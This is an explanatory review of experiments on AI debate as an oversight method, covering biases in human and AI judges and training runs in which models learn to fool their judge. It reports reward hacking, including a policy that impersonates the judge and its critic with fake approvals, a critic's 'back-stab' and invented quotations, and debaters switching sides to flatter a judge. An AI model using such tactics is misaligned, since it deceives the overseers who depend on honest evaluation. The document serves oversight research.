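Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each person answered before and after taking part in either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultation with one copy. In consultations, the copy argued for the truth half the time. The models could quote from reference sources.

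| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The gains reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's margins over consultancy. About half of the 15.2-point margin exists because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point margin was not statistically significant.

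The sceptics started only two points behind, so their general outlook had not misled them much about these claims. This result therefore doesn't show that debate works just as well on people with mistaken beliefs.

Mainstream judges corrected about 43% of their wrong first answers after a debate and 42% after a consultation. They abandoned 13% of their right first answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultation. Having an opponent therefore made little difference to how often these judges corrected their mistakes, but it made a persuasive model less likely to talk them out of right answers.

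Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that people held with low confidence, but only a third of those they held with strong confidence. This fits the worry about belief bias raised in the original debate proposal, although people may also have kept their answers because the questions were hard.

Carro and colleagues gave mistaken beliefs a larger role in their 2026 study. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most people, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept a false account of American policy towards them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question. Each took three turns of at most 100 words.

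Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028), but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study had 507 participants across five experiments. The percentages for this debate experiment are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it.

The 16-point gain is encouraging, but less so than it first appears. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so some of its rise may be a return to normal after an unusually low start. Also, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

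Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time, but the 28% who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time. A developer could use only these confident verdicts, but would then have no verdict on most questions.

People's confidence in an answer is a less reliable sign that it is correct when they check it themselves. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, found that participants trusted an AI system's answers more after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They compared two simple protocols and found no overall advantage for either, so the experiment does not show whether a debate opponent would have helped.

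They also reanalysed earlier work in which people and models had seemed to do well together. The participants had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and the model is right on 48 of the other 60. Together they score 88, which looks like successful oversight even though the person caught none of the model's 12 errors on the questions where oversight was needed. Any debate experiment that reports only the judge's final accuracy could have the same flaw.

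### AI judges in the same debates

When Carro and colleagues gave the debates to AI judges, the results depended on the judge. These are the accuracies of judges that were given no belief in advance.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
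| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debate and could easily be confused by it. GPT-5.2 still improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3-4B got worse. Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but Gemma's almost certainly wasn't, and Gemma ended up doing no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help only when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma too weak to follow them. However, the researchers did not vary the gap directly, and human judges benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest.

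In another condition, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) gave the judge either a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.1% of the questions correctly before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. In both cases, the judge's answers moved further toward its initial belief after it heard both sides.

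Consultancy had the opposite effect on the same judge model. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its initial belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when that belief was true. A single consultant could move the judge in either direction, but a debate always included some argument for the judge's initial belief.

Other judges behaved differently. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its accuracy from 3.5% to only 20.2%. GPT-5.2 had gained the most without an imposed belief, but with a false one its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

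A belief imposed by a prompt may poorly represent one that a model acquired in training. The judge had instructions both to answer from a given point of view and to change its mind if it heard good enough reasons, so a judge that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction. Still, the false beliefs mostly persisted even though a debater argued against them.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges beliefs, using personas that imitated mainstream and sceptical people, and got more encouraging results. After debates on the COVID-19 claims, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues think the difference may come from how strongly an imposed belief overrides what the model already knows. A persona that a model adopts only lightly leaves its knowledge intact, which makes it a weak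 test of bias.

### Several judges for one debate

Carro and colleagues' most successful change was to combine people's individual verdicts into group decisions after collecting them. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy for human judges in the study.

Discussing the case did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups that talked the case over after reading the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When a person discussed the case with two AI models, one arguing for each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this could easily be due to chance.

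The AI panels did worse, partly because of how the researchers built them. They gave each judge a true or a false belief and let one side have a majority of one, so some panels began with most judges holding the false belief. Majority voting raised the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 50.5% to 53.8%. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three, as expected when judges' errors are correlated. Making three copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because discussion led panels that had begun with a true majority to abandon the correct answer.

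The copies tended to follow the majority. In three-judge panels without a consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7%), even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence.

Panels that mixed models from different developers showed the reverse pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in those panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

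### The order of speaking

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared two ways of organising a debate. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's argument for that round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying, and so has the last word. Four models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

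The second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates in five of the six model pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where one debater was much stronger.

An impartial judge might reasonably find the second speaker more convincing, because the second speaker can answer one more argument than the first. The second speaker's advantage therefore need not be a bias in the judge, but the experiment establishes that the format favours one side for reasons unrelated to the question. Simultaneous debates avoid this. Because neither side's text depends on the other's in the same round, experimenters can also show the judge the texts in both orders and average the verdicts.

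People seemed to favour the first speaker in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 369 people judged debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which means they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time in both cases.

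The evidence for what the researchers describe as a substantial order effect is weaker than it looks. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The case for the truth came first in two stories and second in the other two. If the latter two were harder to solve, the results could look the same without any order effect. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of difficulty.

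### Rhetoric

That experiment mainly tested whether dishonest-looking techniques help a debater persuade judges. Liu and colleagues rewrote the arguments of either the truthful side or the other side to use anchoring, jargon, logical fallacies or greater length. This produced 64 manipulated debates and 4 unaltered ones, and each participant judged one debate.

They modelled the choice of the first speaker, side A, as

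log-odds of choosing A = α + β*X*,

where *X* is 1 if A used the technique, −1 if its opponent did and 0 if neither did. A positive β means that the technique attracts votes. To turn β into percentage points, they took half the difference between A's chance of winning when it used the technique and its chance when the opponent did. If those chances were 60% and 43%, the shift would be 8.5 points.

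The actual shift was 8.6 points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimate for each technique was positive, from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques worked on average, but not that any particular one did. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which an impartial judge could fairly count.

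The design could make the estimate either too high or too low for debates in practice. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, and a random piece of jargon would probably have less effect. But a debater that practised against human judges could find techniques that work better on them than the ones tested.

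The opponent also could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's exactly as they had been in the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or a meaningless term that the rewrite had added. Because the opponent was answering the original text, the experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that rhetoric can sway judges even when an opponent is able to answer. The important question for debate, whether a live opponent would expose the tricks, is still open.

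The results weakly suggest that exposing the manipulation could help judges. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just rejected an argument is more likely to call it biased. Similarly, participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might improve their verdicts, or the better judges might have looked for it already.

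### Debaters who know their judge

A debater can also choose its side to match what the judge wants to hear. To test this, Carro and colleagues (2025) first asked each model the subjective questions repeatedly, in different wordings, and kept only those that every model answered consistently. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's answer and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. A model that put duty before retribution, for instance, would face a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice.

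All four models often switched to the judge's side when given a description of the judge, but rarely abandoned their original answers without one. The real judge did not have the described persona and had instructions to be objective, so the description alone caused the switching.

A debater can switch sides on a moral dilemma without lying, just as a barrister can argue for either side. But if debaters choose their own answers to a factual question and know that the judge holds a false belief, both have a reason to argue for that belief. Assigning them opposite sides prevents this, but someone must know in advance which two answers are worth debating.

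However, the models won more often when they argued for the side they had originally favoured. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the questions had no right answers, so this interpretation needs caution. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments outside the debates, it also rated those that went against a model's original view as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewards these qualities might therefore favour the less sincere argument.

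The judge's own opinions probably mattered too. Across repeated simultaneous debates on the same question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were defending it. Any judge would show some of this consistency, because some sides of a dilemma are easier to defend. But if most verdicts depend on the question and hardly at all on the arguments, the judge would usually decide the same way without a debate.

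### Judges and debaters from the same family

None of the studies reported here varied how closely the judge was related to the debaters while holding its ability constant. So they cannot show whether the preference for models from the same family, found in other judging experiments, persists in debates.

The 2026 results from Carro and colleagues can't show whether a judge does worse when the debaters come from its own model family, because every debater was Claude Opus 4.5 and there were no debates between other models for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge from the same family, did worse after the debates, while GPT-5.2 did better. But a preference for Claude's writing would have helped both debaters equally, and Sonnet 4 also differs from GPT-5.2 in ability and training. GPT-4o and Gemma, which are not related to Claude, also did worse.

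Consultancy would be a better test of the preference, because the preference could not cancel out there. But the researchers tested only one AI judge, Sonnet 4, with consultancy, so there is again no other AI judge to compare it with.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, every judge came from the same developer as the debaters. The researchers reran one pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the model used for both debaters, as the judge. The debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, while the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5. These results show no sign of harm from the closer relationship, but the new judge was also more capable, which could have hidden a loss from favouritism.

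The 2025 study had debaters from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but only one judge, from Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates and Claude Sonnet 4 won about half, so the judge did not rank the Anthropic debater highest. But with only one judge, there is no way to tell whether Sonnet 4 deserved to win half its debates, or deserved to win, say, 40% and won the others because the judge favoured it.

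A simple experiment could test whether AI judges favor debaters from their own model family. Researchers could have a Claude model debate a GPT model, with each arguing for the truth half the time, and show the same transcripts to a Claude judge and a GPT judge of similar accuracy. If the Claude debater won 58% of the verdicts from the Claude judge and 50% from the GPT judge, the debaters' skill could not explain the eight-point gap, because both judges would have read the same arguments. Researchers could then rewrite the transcripts in a neutral style to measure how much of the gap depended on the prose.

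### Which biases debate corrected

Debate helped most clearly when judges were too ready to accept or reject whatever they read, provided the critic was a better judge than they were. It also protected people from a persuasive adviser who was wrong. In both cases, the opponent supplied an objection that the judge lacked.

False beliefs were harder to change. People with weak convictions often changed their minds, but people with strong ones mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 came to hold the false beliefs from their prompts more strongly. Debate also did not remove the effects of speaking order, which experimenters had to eliminate by changing the format.

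Debaters are rewarded for winning the verdict, not for being right, so they have a reason to exploit rhetoric and the judge's known opinions. The detective stories give a rough idea of how strong that incentive is. Averaged over the two speaking orders, the truthful side won about 52% of the time, two points better than chance, while using one of the four techniques added 8.6 points. The comparison somewhat understates the advantage of being right, because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty. Even so, a debater in that experiment would have gained more from learning to write manipulatively than from being assigned the right answer.

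## Training runs in which models learn to please a biased judge

None of the debaters in those experiments had practised against their judge. Training gives a model that practice over thousands of attempts, so a bias too small to matter in a single verdict can eventually shape most of what the model writes.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score for an answer as

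score = true quality + bias + noise.

The noise in the judge's scores averages out, but the model can raise its score by producing more of whatever the bias favours. Reward hacking here means training that increases the bias term instead of the true quality.

Suppose a judge accepts 55% of answers written in a confident tone and 50% of equally good answers in a plain one. If 1% of the model's answers are confident at first, the bias inflates its average score by 0.05 percentage points. Now suppose the judge stays the same, but each round of training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 1.1. After 48 rounds about half the answers are confident, and after 100 rounds 99% are. The bias then inflates the average by almost 5 points, about a hundred times as much as at the start.

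Training can only reward what the model writes, so some of a judge's flaws go unexploited. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge that accepted any final answer outside the usual box, right or wrong. One policy began to exploit this flaw at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, not seeded with unboxed answers, wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw.

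### Errors that spread to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to find out which of a judge's errors a model carries over to questions it was not trained on. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and either answered a short factual question or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

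When a grader's errors have no pattern, a model can barely exploit them on new questions. One artificial grader accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised wrong answers that the grader accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted only 35–36% of the model's wrong answers.

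The judge's errors about a whole kind of question did spread. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. The trained model then said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known, including that of the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still knew most of them. To check the cause, they took a more lenient judge and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers about former states. Refusals rose from 5% when it accepted all twelve to 90% when it rejected them all.

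The model could also exaggerate the judge's bias. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with this judge came close to following a rule, refusing 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because the model answered more questions of other kinds.

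A preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. This is expected, since a model can lengthen an answer to any question.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent can limit this process. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob, her critic. A weaker judge, Flash Lite, cast eight votes that determined how the reward was split between them. The judge's weights never changed, and it saw only the debaters' finished text, not their private reasoning.

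On its own, the judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems, the half of the collection held out of training. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without Bob, and trained another copy with the true answers as the reward. In the runs with a judge, they used the true answers only for measurement.

They tracked how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

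MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The hypothetical figures below show why plain accuracy would be a poor measure here.

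| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 68 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 5 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 88% | 77% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.69 | 0.24 |

Late in training, the judge has almost stopped catching mistakes, yet its accuracy is still 77% because most of the answers are right. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by about two-thirds. The MCC would also fall if Bob got the judge to reject right answers, so researchers can use it to detect hacking by either player.

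### Alice without an opponent

When Alice trained alone, her accuracy on new problems rose quickly, peaked and then fell. Her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily declined.

One of Alice's late solutions concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the remaining letters be typed? Alice assumes that the secretary will type letter 9 first after lunch. The order then depends only on which of the first seven letters remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 might already be finished, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the total is 704.

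In this solution, Alice wrote approving comments in the names of the judge and Bob, who took no part in these runs ("Bob: OK, sounds right"). The judge accepted 128. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% nearly all did. She also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's weights were frozen, so Alice had presumably learned to write in a way that made it check less.

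A model can also fool a judge without such tricks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic. In one case, a judge almost five times the size of the model it was judging accepted an answer in which every step was correct except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang's smallest policy, with half a billion parameters, started at 33% accuracy. After 150 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge accepted 91% of its answers to test problems, up from 57%, but its accuracy had fallen to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang instead rewarded the same policy for true answers, it ended at 32%. It therefore failed to improve even without the judges, but they probably caused the larger drops in accuracy.

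Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler remedies before relying on debate. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, but Alice learned to hack the judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to present her work in short numbered steps, but her accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

### Alice with an opponent

With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

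| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading Alice alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reading Alice and Bob | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training with debate scored 74.74, compared with 72.63 for the judge alone and 77.30 for the true answers, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. It took longer to peak, partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

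The two-point gain is the weaker of the two results. The 45% depends on a single run with true answers. The paper also puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more in practice because a developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks. With Alice alone, training would probably continue past that point, and the rising reward would make the model appear to be improving.

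Bob also changed during training. In most runs his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and at first he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because confirming a correct solution earned him almost nothing. In some of his objections he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

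The rewards also overrode instructions to mislead. When prompted to give wrong answers, Alice started with low accuracy but eventually reached about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because the bad behaviour came from a prompt rather than from earlier training.

### When the judge gets weaker

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. When Alice argued alone, she hacked this judge very quickly. Bob's critique slowed the hacking, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, whose performance was already holding up.

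The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the question. Alice answered with bold type, capitals and accusations of her own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had the rebuttal, so the extra turn seems to have helped.

Kenton and colleagues argue that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own ability may matter more than the gap between judge and policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy needed about 90 steps to fool a 7-billion-parameter judge to a set level. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy needed only about 26 steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, even though that judge was larger relative to its policy. With only 12 pairings of policy and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.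 The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one pairing, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy.

The researchers also tested whether an honest critic could correct the judge. They kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob whenever the judge reached the true verdict, but Bob improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for stating the true verdict himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. So Bob could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its votes too noisy.

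### The critic and the judge's taste for length

The stable results depended on limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. In early experiments without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias, its tendency to favour longer text. Alice's accuracy also collapsed in these runs, according to Kenton and colleagues' post on the experiment. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

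The main finding is therefore that debate protected the judge from Alice after the researchers had protected it from Bob. They knew which bias to block because Bob's wins made it obvious and the known correct answers showed the harm. On a task without known answers, repeated wins for Bob could also mean that Alice's work was bad.

A word limit also blocks only one bias. At 150 words, Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held steady. Another drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a judge that could not have found them itself. The limit did not apply to Bob's private reasoning, so he could still search for an error at length, but he had to describe it briefly.

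Bob also has the advantage of speaking second, so he can fit his critique to Alice's finished solution. The post describes this as partly a benefit, because Alice has to write a solution that survives whatever Bob says. But this only helps if a correct solution can survive. If Bob wins every debate, Alice gets no reward for either right or wrong answers, and her training no longer favours the right ones.

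### Rising accuracy with a misled judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics, one proposing a solution and the other criticising it. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between those of a model trained on the judge's opinion alone and a model trained on true answers. But in the longer of two debate formats, the judge got much worse after the first 50 steps and rejected more and more correct solutions.

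The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this the "back-stab" strategy.

The proposer learned even though the judge rejected most of its correct work, probably because of how the reward was calculated. The researchers ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the average reward from each debate's reward, so the proposer learned from the differences between its attempts. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones at first, but only 25% and 5% after the critic has learned to bluster. The judge now rejects most right answers, but still accepts them more often than wrong ones. Subtracting the average removes the effect of harshness applied to every answer.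 Such harshness prevents learning only when the judge rejects everything, which may be what happened at DeepMind without word limits.

The study is preliminary. It reports one random seed, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting policy had nearly mastered these problems, and suspect that this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it with a limit of 768 tokens per turn. The critic still had room for several hundred words, far more than Bob had. This extra room and the weaker judge could each explain part of the difference between the two studies.

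The judge's decline may be tolerable as long as accuracy rises and developers keep only the proposer, as both teams intend. If developers also want to use the trained critic and judge to check work after training, a critic that calls everything wrong is of little use.

### Does the critic need training?

Debate training first helped a judge in a reading comprehension task. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories that the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts, because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, while training consultants produced no such gain.

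During training, the debaters also came to quote about twice as much of the story, while the consultants came to repeat themselves. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its view of which debaters were more persuasive almost matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

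However, the debaters' replies to each other barely affected the verdicts. The judge was just as accurate after single-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other. The benefit seems to have come mainly from letting the judge compare two cases, and from training debaters in a setting where an empty argument looked bad beside a well-supported one.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) examines whether the critic needs training. The group imitated training with best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the judge picks its favourite. This can expose a bias quickly. If 5% of answers contain something that always fools the judge, the best of 20 will contain it 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

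The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge in the main experiments was Qwen3.6-35B. On programming problems, picking the judge's favourite solution made the proposer win more often but reduced its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of many critiques, which stands in for training the critic, made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

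Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-*N* sampling only selects among answers a model already writes, whereas training can develop tricks that work across many questions, including tricks for getting past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit of best-of-*N* sampling. Its main analysis also covers only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

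### Related judges and checkable answers

In all of these runs, models exploit what a judge likes or fails to notice, but none of the runs isolates the effect of a judge favouring models related to it. Kenton and colleagues say that their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data. They did not repeat the experiment with an equally capable judge from another developer, so their results can't show how much of Alice's early success came from sounding like the judge.

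Wells and colleagues used two judges, a Llama model and the same Qwen model that was debating. The Qwen judge resisted the critic for longer, but it was also far better at the task. Wang's experiment allows more comparisons. The table shows results for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with five judges. Initial skill is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

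| Judge | Same family as the policy | Initial skill | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Yes | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | No | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |

The three judges in the middle started with nearly equal skill. By the end, the one from the policy's model family accepted more wrong answers than the Llama judge but fewer than the OLMo judge, so there is no sign that sharing a family with the policy made a judge easier to fool. The judge that was hardest to fool also came from the policy's family, and it was the most skilled at the start. Family could still have an effect, but one small enough to be hidden by the differences in skill and size.

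Nearly all of these tasks also have answers that a program can check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions of value or taste. But mathematics has its own drawback for debate, because an answer can be correct even if a step in the reasoning is flawed. Their judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound, so even after Bob exposed a flawed step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. Debate could therefore work better on tasks where one serious flaw is enough to reject the work, provided the judge can recognise the flaw without an answer key.

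## AI judges in use at AI developers

In the training experiments, researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. Developers also use AI judges on questions with no answer key, such as how much of a company's research its own models now do.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, rates AI's involvement in work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes this as AI "leading" the work. Claude led 26% of the work in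 August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge then assigned the rating levels.

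A separate judge means that no copy of Claude has to grade its own investigation, but if the investigating copy overstates Claude's part in a task, a judge that reads the same way may well accept the account. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for the published figure. Suppose the judge wrongly rates a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4 and makes no other mistakes. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, a reported 26% then corresponds to a true share of about 19%. Most of the rise since February would still be real if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

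It isn't obvious which way Claude would lean when rating its own independence at work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, while Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers higher than other judges did. Neither result is much evidence of how a model would rate its independence. The closest thing to ground truth would be to have the people who worked on a random sample of tasks rate them, though they might misremember or flatter themselves too.

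Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and have them monitor these figures.

### An outside review and a review by Claude

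METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already had extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data, including a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

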